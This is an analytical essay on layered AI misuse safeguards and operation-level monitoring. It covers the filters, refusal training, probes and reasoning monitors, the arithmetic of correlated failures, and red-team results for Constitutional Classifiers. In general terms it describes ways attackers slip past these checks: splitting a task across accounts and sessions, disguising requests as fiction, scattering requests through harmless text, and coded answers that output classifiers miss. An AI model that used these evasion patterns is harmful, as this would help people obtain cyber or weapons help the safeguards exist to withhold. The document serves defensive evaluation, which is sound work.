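# Layered AI Safeguards and Operation-Level Monitoring Against Adaptive Attackers

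## What the safeguards are and what it would mean for them to be reliable

Companies that offer large AI models, like OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, forbid customers to use them for serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. They enforce this rule with safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that stops or deters harmful use of a model, from training the model to refuse certain requests to closing the accounts of people who keep making them. No known safeguard works every time, so developers use several layers of them that a harmful request has to pass. Increasingly, they also look for signs of misuse across many conversations and accounts.

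Can a developer rely on layers of imperfect safeguards, plus monitoring, when an attacker is looking for gaps? The question matters more as models improve. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. The safety of such a model depends heavily on its safeguards.

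### One request, from login to ban

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes a hypothetical developer with the safeguards that Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) expect the leading companies to use. If a customer asked the developer's model to write a working attack on a hospital's computer network, the safeguards would apply roughly in this order.

The developer checks customers before they can type anything. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe uses know-your-customer checks, which verify identity as banks do, mainly to make it hard for a person who loses one account to open another. Access can also vary by customer. For example, OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first.

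The next safeguard is an input filter, which runs before the main model produces anything. The filter is a classifier, a program (often itself an AI model) that sorts text into harmful and harmless. If the filter rates a request as harmful, the system rejects it and logs the incident.

The model itself may still refuse a request that passes the filter, because the developer has trained it to decline such requests. People get around this training with jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should withhold. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. This gap may overstate the progress if the 59% comes from prompts like those in the fixed jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Automated attackers had produced those prompts against OpenAI's older models,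 and the company expected those models to do badly.

When the model does answer, an output filter reads the request and the answer together and can block the answer before the customer sees it. The input filter, the model's refusal and the output filter make up the safeguard pipeline, the layers that a single request goes through. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) names the same three as the usual components.

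Whatever gets through the pipeline leaves a record, and the developer can go over it later. OpenAI lists "offline detection and threat disruption" among Astra's layers. Later review matters because a patient customer need not ask for the hospital attack outright. They can cut it into small questions, each innocent enough, and spread them over a week and four accounts. All the activity that serves one harmful goal, however many sessions, accounts or tools it runs through, is one operation. Request-level monitoring judges each request or conversation by itself and may find nothing wrong with any of them. Operation-level monitoring judges activity across sessions and accounts together. (Research papers also call it stateful, cross-session or batch-level monitoring.)

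Flagging a request has no effect unless the provider then enforces its rules, which can mean blocking or slowing requests, human review, a ban or a report to the police. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans them, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. OpenAI also has a milder option. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of borderline requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

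The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards limit what a person with access can get out of a model, access safeguards keep people away from it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working without acting on requests themselves. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper maintains its safeguards by paying for reports of new jailbreaks, buying jailbreaks on black markets when the price drops to what a beginner could pay, and updating the model and its filters every 24 hours. Without this work, a pipeline that tested well at launch becomes less reliable as users discover new jailbreaks.

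### Where defence in depth comes from

Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. AI researchers sometimes credit the idea to cybersecurity, as McKenzie and colleagues do, but it is older. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, the commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces the term to the First World War, when the French and German armies built deep systems of connected trenches so that breaking the front line would not let an enemy through. During the Second World War, the builders of the plutonium reactors at Hanford borrowed the military language and spoke of "lines of defense": sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling, and a last-ditch shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor. The phrase "defence in depth" seems to have entered nuclear use at Hanford in 1958. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied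 it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

By the 1990s nuclear engineers had a formal version of layered defence. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) sets out five levels: preventing abnormal operation, controlling it when it occurs, safety systems for accidents, management of severe accidents, and emergency response outside the plant. Each level takes over when the one before it fails. The report calls the independence of the levels a key element, and it singles out fire, flooding and earthquakes as hazards that could impair several levels at once. When several layers fail together for one shared reason, it is called a common-cause failure. The glossary of the US health-care research agency AHRQ describes such failures as distressingly common in hospitals, and much of the value of stacking filters on an AI model depends on how common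 they are among those filters.

The best-known picture of layered defences comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) draws the parts of an organisation, from its top decision makers to its defences, as planes standing one behind another. An accident needs a "trajectory of opportunity" through the defences, so it has several causes, none of them sufficient alone. Some are active failures, which are errors by the people at the controls. Others are latent failures, which are poor decisions made long before that lie dormant until something sets them off. The comparison to Swiss cheese came later. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes in 1987, Reason added the holes, and Rob Lee proposed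 the cheese in the early 1990s. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), which made the picture famous, compares each layer to a slice of cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. Harm usually comes only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Reason's 1990 paper also warns that elaborate defences make a system opaque to those who run it, a point that people who borrow the picture tend to leave out.

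### A hazard that looks for the holes

That picture relies largely on chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a 2005 paper on the metaphor, describes holes that open and close at random, and contrasts this randomness with deliberate action. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the defence works and changes the attack in response, so unlike a flood, they can look for another way in when a layer blocks them. They can keep the wording that got past one layer while working on the next, and once they have an attack that gets past every layer, they can reuse it until the developer blocks it.

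Nuclear plants use layered defences against accidents, but the approach does not carry over neatly to intruders. Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, notes that engineers have plenty of guidance on independent levels for safety but none for security. He argues that barriers against an intruder are not independent, because they all serve to detect or delay, and both need a response. A fence that delays an intruder for ten minutes is useful if the guards arrive in eight. The parallel with AI is close, since the pipeline mostly delays attackers, monitoring detects them, and enforcement plays the role of the guards.

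How much delay is enough depends on the attacker, and the AI Security Institute advises developers to specify which attackers they have in mind when they state what their safeguards must achieve. Three kinds of attacker serve as reference points here.

- **The novice.** Clymer and colleagues define a novice as an individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. They count it as a misuse attempt once the person has put in more than two weeks. A novice mostly copies jailbreaks that other people have found.
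- **The skilled individual.** This person knows the harmful field, or knows how to break AI safeguards, or both. The money may be no greater than the novice's, but the person can invent new jailbreaks, write tools to test them, and keep at it for months.
- **The well-funded group.** A criminal organisation or a state service has several specialists, money for many accounts and for AI systems that search for jailbreaks automatically, and perhaps a year or more to wait. It can lose accounts without losing the operation.

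The gap between the first two can shrink quickly if a skilled individual finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, because a novice then only has to paste it in. A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". Clymer and colleagues also require its answers to be as good as unrestricted access would give, and its method to be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out.

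### Counting successes and mistakes

Suppose a developer pays a team of testers, called a red team, to attack its own system. The team writes 50 harmful requests and tries each in ten different wordings. Of the 500 attempts, 20 succeed, and these successes involve ten of the 50 requests. The developer could then correctly report an attack success rate of either 4% of attempts or 20% of requests.

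A monitor checks the logs afterwards and flags 400 of the 500 harmful attempts, so its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, is 80%. It also flags 100 of 10,000 harmless conversations from ordinary customers, a false-positive rate of 1%. The developer can usually raise recall by setting the monitor to flag conversations more readily, but this also increases false positives. OpenAI warned its customers that Astra's checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

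Recall doesn't measure how early a monitor flags an operation. A flag raised the day after a five-day operation ends still counts towards recall. Time to detection is how many steps, or how long, an operation runs before the monitor flags it.

Published success rates also depend on whether they cover one attempt or several. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report, gives a success rate of about 50% for prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) when the attacker has ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would be about 7% per attempt, which sounds much safer but describes the same defence. In the test described in OpenAI's system card, automated attackers adapt to the model's answers, and the model passes for a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives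 no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI tested the model without its production filters, so the result covers only one layer.

A success rate also depends on the attack as much as on the defence. McKenzie and colleagues built a layered pipeline and tested it with a set of questions about catastrophic misuse. Conventional attacks all failed, but an attack they had designed for layered defences succeeded on 71% of the questions against the same pipeline. The researchers had made the filters strict by allowing a false-positive rate of 15%, which they consider far above what a practical system could tolerate.

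### Three standards of reliability

People disagree over whether safeguards "work" partly because they mean different things by the word. Safeguards can be judged by at least three standards.

**(a) Nothing gets through.** One successful attack would disprove this claim, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. Nuclear engineers do not claim this for their plants. The IAEA's advisory group wrote that there can be no guarantee against conditions worse than those the designers planned for. OpenAI does not claim it for Astra either, and says only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

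**(b) A stated attacker gets through with low probability.** For example, the claim might be that a novice with $30,000 and three months has less than a 1% chance of getting complete help with one particular kind of weapon. Testers can gather evidence for or against such a claim if it specifies the attacker, the resources, the harm and the probability. OpenAI's claim for Astra is closest to this standard, but *Path to Astra* gives no probability and does not specify how skilled or well funded its "malicious actors" might be.

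**(c) Getting through takes more time or resources than the attacker can spend, or takes too long to do unnoticed.** The safeguards can still hold even if everyone knows that a jailbreak exists. Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards largely by the time needed to evade them. Their testers record how many hours they need to get harmful requests answered, and the developer adds time for every ban they would have received, then compares the total with the time a novice would be willing to spend. If evasion takes 300 hours and most novices give up after 100, most novices fail. Safeguards can also achieve (c) through Gregoire's fence, which requires the monitor to flag the operation and enforcement to follow before the attacker finishes.

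Standard (c) allows for leakier filters than the other standards do, so it depends most on the safeguards behind them. Whether a system meets it also depends on prices. An AI tool that finds jailbreaks automatically replaces 300 hours of a person's work with a computing bill, and a group with a hundred accounts can treat a ban as a small running cost. A system may therefore meet (c) against a novice but fall far short of it against such a group. Whether (c) is enough also depends on the kind of harm. An intrusion into a hospital network takes many steps, and a provider that notices halfway can still prevent most of the damage. But if a single answer would give an attacker the one thing they lacked, noticing afterwards is too late, and only (b), with a very small number in it, would be good enough.

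## The Swiss cheese argument and its arithmetic

The argument for stacking safeguards is that each layer stops most attacks and different layers miss different ones, so only a few attacks get past all of them. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, gives the version for industrial accidents: if the barriers are independent and each has a small probability of failing, the probability that all fail at once is "exceedingly small".

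An adaptive attacker can weaken every step of the Swiss cheese argument. A layer that misses 10% of the attacks in a test may miss far more of the attacks written by someone who has studied it. Two layers may mostly miss different attacks, but the attacker looks for ones that both miss. Even if only a few attacks get through every layer, one may be enough. How much this weakens the argument can be partly calculated.

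### Multiplying the misses

Take a pipeline made of an input filter, the model's own refusals and an output filter, and suppose that each misses 10% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely, the product rule gives the share that passes all three:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Three mediocre layers make a pipeline that stops 999 requests in 1,000, and a fourth of the same quality would make it 9,999 in 10,000. Much of the appeal of layering comes from this multiplication, which is correct only if the layers are independent. The rule that holds in every case is a chain of conditional probabilities:

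P(all three miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

A developer who tests each layer separately gets three numbers, but only the first belongs in this formula. The other two terms describe how a layer performs on requests that the earlier layers let through, which are not a typical sample. A request that gets past the input filter because its author disguised it as a scene from a novel may well get past the output filter for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the second and third layers are copies of the first, they add nothing and the pipeline misses 10%. But if the developer trains the second layer on the first layer's misses, it may catch more than 90% of them, and the pipeline then does better than the product rule predicts.

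The later terms also take many test requests to measure. Of 10,000 harmful test requests, about 1,000 would get past the first layer and, if the layers are independent, about 100 would get past the second. The developer's estimate for the third layer would rest on those roughly 100 cases.

### When a tenth of the misses have a shared cause

Reliability engineers have a simple way to put common-cause failures into the arithmetic, the beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s. It splits each component's probability of failure, Q, into two parts. A fraction β (beta) of it comes from causes that disable all the components together, and the rest comes from causes that disable one component alone. A system of *n* layers fails if the shared cause strikes or if all the layers happen to fail separately, so that, leaving out a tiny overlap:

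P(all miss) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

In the pipeline above, Q is 10%. Suppose β is one tenth, so that a tenth of each layer's misses have a shared cause. Then 1% of harmful requests get past every layer because of that cause, and each layer independently misses another 9%. The total that gets through is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.07%, more than ten times the 0.1% that the product rule gave. The shared cause accounts for over 90% of the requests that get through.

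The chain of conditional probabilities makes it easier to see where the protection goes. The first layer misses 10% of requests, as before. The second misses about 18% of what reaches it and the third about 59%, because by then most of the remaining requests are ones that no layer can recognise. Further layers run into the same problem:

| Number of layers, each missing 10% | Share that gets through if misses are independent | Share that gets through if a tenth of the misses have a shared cause |
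|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

Adding layers cannot bring the total miss rate below 1% while the shared cause remains. Halving the shared part of the misses, from a tenth to a twentieth, lowers the three-layer pipeline's rate to about 0.59%, a far larger reduction than a fourth or fifth layer would give. A developer that can afford only one improvement should therefore find out what its layers have in common before buying another layer.

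The common element might be technical, such as a language that none of the filters learned well, or it might be a management decision. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 1993 version of Reason's diagram with a separate path for the direct effect of managers' decisions on the barriers. For example, an AI company might loosen all its filters in the same week because paying customers have complained about false positives.

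The beta-factor model has two weaknesses. It assumes that a shared cause disables either all the layers or none, although a real one might disable two out of three. More seriously, it treats β as a fixed property of the equipment, which engineers can estimate from past failures. According to an IAEA guide, the common-cause events in a plant model stand for dependencies whose mechanisms the model does not represent explicitly. For a pump, using a number in place of a mechanism is a reasonable stopgap. But an attacker may work out the mechanism and then send only requests that exploit it. In the example, someone who knows what the shared 1% looks like gets through every time, so the developer's measured rate of 1.07% is a poor guide to that person's success rate.

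### Trying again, and using the same attack again

Attackers can also repeat themselves. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability that 1,000 tries all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 1.07% a try, 100 tries are enough for a 66% chance. Typing 1,000 tries by hand would take a person a long week, but a script can run them easily.

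Real tries are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. If a filter always classifies the same text the same way, sending that text a thousand times is no better than sending it once. The pipeline may also block some requests more reliably than others. Suppose that one harmful request in ten gets through on 1% of tries and the other nine never do. The average over all tries is still 0.1%, but an attacker who needs the answer to one particular request, and tries it 1,000 times, has only about a 10% chance of getting it, because nine times out of ten it is a request that never gets through. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers who can tell which wordings came close will improve on them, and their five-hundredth try may be much more likely to succeed than their first. Bans and rate limits help by reducing *n*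 and leaving attackers less opportunity to learn.

A reusable attack causes more trouble than any of this. Suppose two pipelines each let through 0.1% of attempts. In the first, every attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success. In the second, one wording in 1,000 always works and the rest always fail. A tester who sends 1,000 random attempts to each would probably not notice a difference. But an attacker who wants 50 answers would need about 50,000 attempts against the first pipeline. Against the second, they would need about 1,000 to find the wording that works, then one for each further answer. They can also share the wording with other people, who will then succeed on every attempt. The damage may spread between companies too. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that when hackers find an unknown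 flaw in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits another system with the same weakness.

People often report the average miss rate and the worst case as though they were the same quantity. The average miss rate measures how a pipeline performs on a collection of requests. It is the right measure for the random hazards in Reason's picture, provided the collection resembles what will actually happen. The worst case is how the pipeline performs on the input that suits the attacker best. If any input works reliably, the worst case is a 100% attack success rate, however low the average miss rate is.

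A real attacker's result lies somewhere between the two, depending on how well they can search. This is why McKenzie and colleagues got such different results from conventional attacks and from their own attack on layered defences. Both results correctly measure the same pipeline, but neither is the fixed miss rate that the product rule requires, because the rate changed with the attacker.

### Whether more layers can be worse

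OscarD (2025) accepts the usual reasons for layering but argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that it can be the wrong choice. Layers that depend on the same thing fail together, like alarms, cameras and digital locks on one power supply. An intelligent adversary can aim at the weakest point of each layer, and a sufficiently capable one may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. A commenter, Chris Leong, compared weak layers to a line of six children in front of a tank. OscarD argues that one highly secure layer would be better in cases like these.

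The numbers above support this up to a point. Three independent layers that each miss 10% easily beat a single layer that misses 1%. But if a tenth of their misses have a shared cause, they let through 1.07%, and the single layer is slightly better. Another commenter objected that safety engineers do not see this as a choice. Barriers are imperfect, so engineers should use several, but that does not excuse making any of them weak. OscarD answered that budgets are limited, so spending on one layer leaves less for the others. That seems right, but a developer can choose one very strong layer over many weak ones only if somebody knows how to build it, and nobody has shown such a layer for AI misuse. A developer usually has to decide what to work on for the next month, which depends on the conditional miss rates of its existing layers.

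OscarD also concedes that even a layer that seldom stops a capable attacker may delay them, use up their resources or reveal that an attack is under way. A count of blocked requests omits these benefits. An output filter that blocks nothing the input filter lets through looks worthless under the product rule, but it may be valuable if its flags reach a human reviewer who closes the account. OscarD weighs these benefits against the added complexity. Every new component interacts with the others, gives attackers more to exploit and makes it easier for the developer to overlook a mistake in its own safety argument. This concern resembles Reason's old warning about opaque defences.

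Safety scientists were debating Reason's Swiss cheese model long before AI developers borrowed it. In their review of the debate, Larouzee and Le Coze quote Nancy Leveson's complaint that the model is just another version of a 1930s theory in which accidents unfold like falling dominoes, and that it assumes the barriers are independent. Sidney Dekker objects that people who think of a system as separate parts will check the quality of each part and fail to consider the whole.

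Hopkins defends Reason against both. He points out that in a row of dominoes, the first fall is enough to bring down the last. In Reason's model, the failure of one barrier normally leaves the next one standing, and an accident needs all of them to fail. This answers the comparison to dominoes but not the complaint about independence. Hopkins grants in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, though he adds that "this is not the fault of the model". He also writes that major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, for organisational reasons that may be few in number, rather than because of an extremely improbable coincidence. In reliability engineering terms, he is describing a high β, which puts him closer to the critics on this point than either side's tone suggests.

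Other criticisms are that the picture does not show how to find the slices and holes in a real organisation, and that it is static. Safeguard's *pure reason* recalls that Reason once drew a mouse nibbling at one of the layers, but that the cheese could never show how defences erode. Reason conceded that no experiment could refute the model, but replied that he had never meant it to be scientific on that level. The Safety of Work, a podcast by two safety researchers at Griffith University, calls this the worst excuse an academic could give. Larouzee and Le Coze, by contrast, value the model as a picture that engineers, managers and regulators can all discuss, though they report that its users disagree about what it means. In one survey of health professionals who knew the model well, most chose fixing a hole as a way to make a system safer, but few chose adding a barrier.

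For AI safeguards, the Swiss cheese model's static picture is probably a bigger problem than its lack of instructions. A tester can easily define the slices, since an input filter is a distinct program with a record of its decisions. The holes are harder to define because they change with every model update and new jailbreak. If a tester measures the overlap between two filters' holes in March, the result may be wrong by June.

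### A proof that no set of guardrails is complete

According to NIST's June 2026 announcement, Vassilev proved that no finite set of guardrails (roughly, safeguards) is "universally robust" against adversarial prompts. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in IEEE Security & Privacy, adapts a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics.

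Vassilev begins with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its policy blocks infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. A "checker" enforces the policy, and it accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument then follows a version of Gödel's theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

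1. For a blocked prompt *x* and a number *n*, take the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n*". There are only finitely many programs of length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
2. Suppose that the checker could verify the statement for one of those prompts. Then somebody could write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs the prompt in question.
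3. This search program is short. Most of it stays the same whatever *n* is, and writing down *n* itself takes only about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits for a million. For a large enough *n*, the program is much shorter than *n*.
4. So a program shorter than *n* outputs *x*, which contradicts the statement that the checker has just verified. The checker can therefore never verify the statement, even where it is true.

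Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof contains no step that leads from the statement the checker cannot verify to a successful jailbreak, so it does not establish the claim in NIST's announcement. That statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt the policy already blocks. Failing to prove how long those programs must be does not let the prompt through. For example, the four steps apply in full to a filter that rejects every prompt, yet nothing gets past that filter.

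*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a more careful result for guardrails that decide whether an AI agent may run a given program. It calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. It shows that no algorithm can be both, for any nontrivial set of dangerous programs defined by what they do. Rejecting every program would make a guardrail sound but useless, so the limit is on catching everything harmful without false positives. The paper also shows that a finite blacklist always lets some dangerous program through, because there are infinitely many of them. This second result is closer to NIST's wording, although an AI classifier differs from a blacklist because it is a finite program that can sort any number of new inputs.

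Unlike the ideal system, real ones accept prompts only up to a certain length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev's paper has a separate theorem for real systems, but in one of its two cases the statement about program length is false, so a checker's inability to verify it is hardly a defect. In a finite setting, logic no longer rules out a perfect filter. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which is otherwise pessimistic about verification, notes that exhaustive search can certify the safety of any one fixed finite structure. For a chatbot, that would mean checking every possible prompt. Vassilev observes that Earth lacks the resources to do this, and he is surely right, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read, already allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens.

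The most persuasive argument in Vassilev's paper does not rely on a theorem. He points out that a request to explain how people break the encryption banks use might come from someone interested in history, a student of cryptography or a criminal. If all three type the same words, a filter that reads only those words has to give them the same answer, so it will either help the criminal or turn away the other two. Improving the filter cannot change that, because telling the three apart requires other information, such as who is asking or what else they have asked for.

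Even if NIST's claim is true and every set of guardrails has some prompt that gets past it, this rules out only standard (a), that nothing gets through. A system could still meet standard (b), a low probability of success for a stated attacker, or standard (c), a cost or delay too great for the attacker. Banks use combination locks even though the right combination opens them, because a thief has to find it before a guard comes. Vassilev himself says that his proof gives attackers no recipe for constructing a prompt. The proof also doesn't show how many prompts would work or how long it would take to find one.

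His own advice is a version of standard (c). NIST's announcement lists constant red-teaming, continuous updates of the guardrails, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He says the goal is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He is less sure that language models can get there as easily as ordinary software. Finding and using unknown flaws in conventional programs has often taken the resources of a state, but a chatbot accepts ordinary language, in which people can hide the same intention in practically limitless ways. To find out how hard attacks can be made, people have to try to break real systems and record how long it takes them.

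## How the layers that judge single requests work, and why they fail together

Four kinds of safeguard can judge a request while the model is handling it: refusal training, classifiers that check the text, probes that check the model's internal calculations, and monitors that check its written reasoning. How much a second layer adds to the first depends largely on how differently the two work. Filters trained on the same examples and applied to the same text will probably miss many of the same attacks.

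### What goes into each layer and what comes out

A model with refusal training takes in the whole conversation, up to the latest message, and either answers or refuses. The developer pays for the training once, so the check adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer, but jailbreaks often get past it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried thousands of disguised questions about chemical weapons on a Claude model that had only its refusal training, and 86% succeeded. Training a model to refuse attacks that had already worked did not reliably fix this, because what it learned on ordinary text did not always carry over to settings such as computer code.

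The input and output filters are usually text classifiers, which score how likely a text is to be harmful. The system blocks any text that scores above a threshold the developer has chosen. A developer can make a prompted classifier by giving a general-purpose language model written instructions on what to flag, or a fine-tuned classifier by training a model on labelled examples. Both require a second model to process the text, and larger classifiers cost more to run. Text classifiers tend to miss disguised harmful content, and content that looks harmful only alongside something the classifier does not process.

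Probes avoid most of that cost. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which encode what it has worked out about the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

*x* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has to compute *x* anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Probes tend to fail on kinds of input that were missing from their training examples.

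Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that text for signs that the model is working on something harmful. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation FAR.AI, recommends screening the reasoning as well as the input and output. It suggests that longer reasoning makes a model harder to jailbreak, partly because it gives a monitor more evidence. However, the monitor also has to read more text, and the reasoning can be longer than the answer. A reasoning monitor probably misses some of the same attacks as refusal training, because if a request is disguised well enough that the model treats it as harmless, the model's reasoning is likely to describe a harmless task.

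### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues, who work mostly at Anthropic, built an input classifier and an output classifier from a written list of rules, which they call a constitution. They did it in four steps:

1. They wrote down categories of harmful and harmless content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
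2. A language model without refusal training wrote requests in every category, and answers to them.
3. Software multiplied these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
4. The researchers trained the classifiers on the results, mixed with ordinary harmless text.

If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the lists and generate new examples. Including the harmless list improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%, probably because it helped them learn the boundary more precisely.

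The output classifier scores an answer token by token and can stop it partway through, so the customer may receive part of a harmful answer before the block. In a test on about 10,000 answers to jailbreaks, the text released before the block was harmful in 1.17% of cases.

To test a prototype, the researchers paid people to try to break it. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and about 183 actively took part. The testers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give, though nine got more than six answered at that level. When the researchers required full detail,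 no report got more than five questions answered.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it far too strict to sell. An automated grader counted how many expected pieces of information each answer contained, and the most successful testers mostly exploited this by rewording questions until they were almost harmless or by obtaining very long answers that collected points through volume. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary for general readers, mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty programme, but it is unclear whether this was the same programme.

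The researchers also measured what each layer contributed, using a random tenth of the testers' prompts. An attack counted as a success if the answer had at least half the detail of an unrestricted one. A model with no safeguards gave such answers to about 16% of the prompts. This rate was probably low because the testers had distorted their questions so much to get them past the filters. Refusal training lowered the rate to about 14%, the input classifier to 2% and the output classifier to 0.5%.

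These are the conditional rates needed to calculate the layers' combined effect. Refusal training let through about seven-eighths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, the input classifier let through about a seventh of those, and the output classifier let through a quarter of the attacks that got past both. A quarter seems poor, but the output classifier could be weak in general or weak on the attacks that the input classifier misses. To find out which, the researchers would also have to measure the output classifier by itself, and this comparison adds the layers in only one order.

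Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version of the classifiers from a smaller model, with an expanded harmless list and reset thresholds. On 5,681 attempts that used disguises absent from the training data, attack success fell from 86% to under 5%. The collection of attempts was fixed, so nobody was adapting them to the new classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and compute rose by 23.7%.

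Wrongful refusals affect some users more than the average shows. On harmless chemistry questions from real users, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On the chemistry part of GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the classifiers wrongly flagged 26%. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that small ones lack the chemistry knowledge needed to distinguish hard questions from dangerous ones.

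Sharma and colleagues also illustrated how partial protection could affect someone carrying out a 50-step process in which every step must succeed. They assumed a 95% chance of success per step with full answers and 50% with half the detail. Their best tester got full answers to six questions in ten, so they assumed that an attacker gets full detail for 60% of steps and half detail for the rest. This lowers the average chance per step from 95% to 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 from about 8% to about 0.0002%. They rightly call this an illustration, because it applies the product rule again and leaves out that a real person whose step fails can ask another question and retry.

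### A cheap probe in front of a stronger classifier

Further testing at Anthropic exposed two kinds of attack on the paired classifiers. One kind scatters a harmful request through harmless material so that the input classifier misses it. The other gets the model to answer in disguised terms so that the output classifier, which reads only the answer, doesn't recognize the harmful content. The disguises also give the attacker less accurate answers. On another part of GPQA, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under a second. Cunningham and colleagues found this difference worrying because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

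Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. A riddle about food may look innocent alone but not beside the message that set up the code. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the older pair, so the researchers put a small classifier in front of a larger one and passed on only the suspicious exchanges, an arrangement called a cascade. In the final version, a linear probe replaces the small classifier and scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a fine-tuned classifier reads both sides of the conversation. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier.

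Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack all four designs. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gave.

| Design | Compute, relative to the older pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
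| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% in 2025. That saving is credible.

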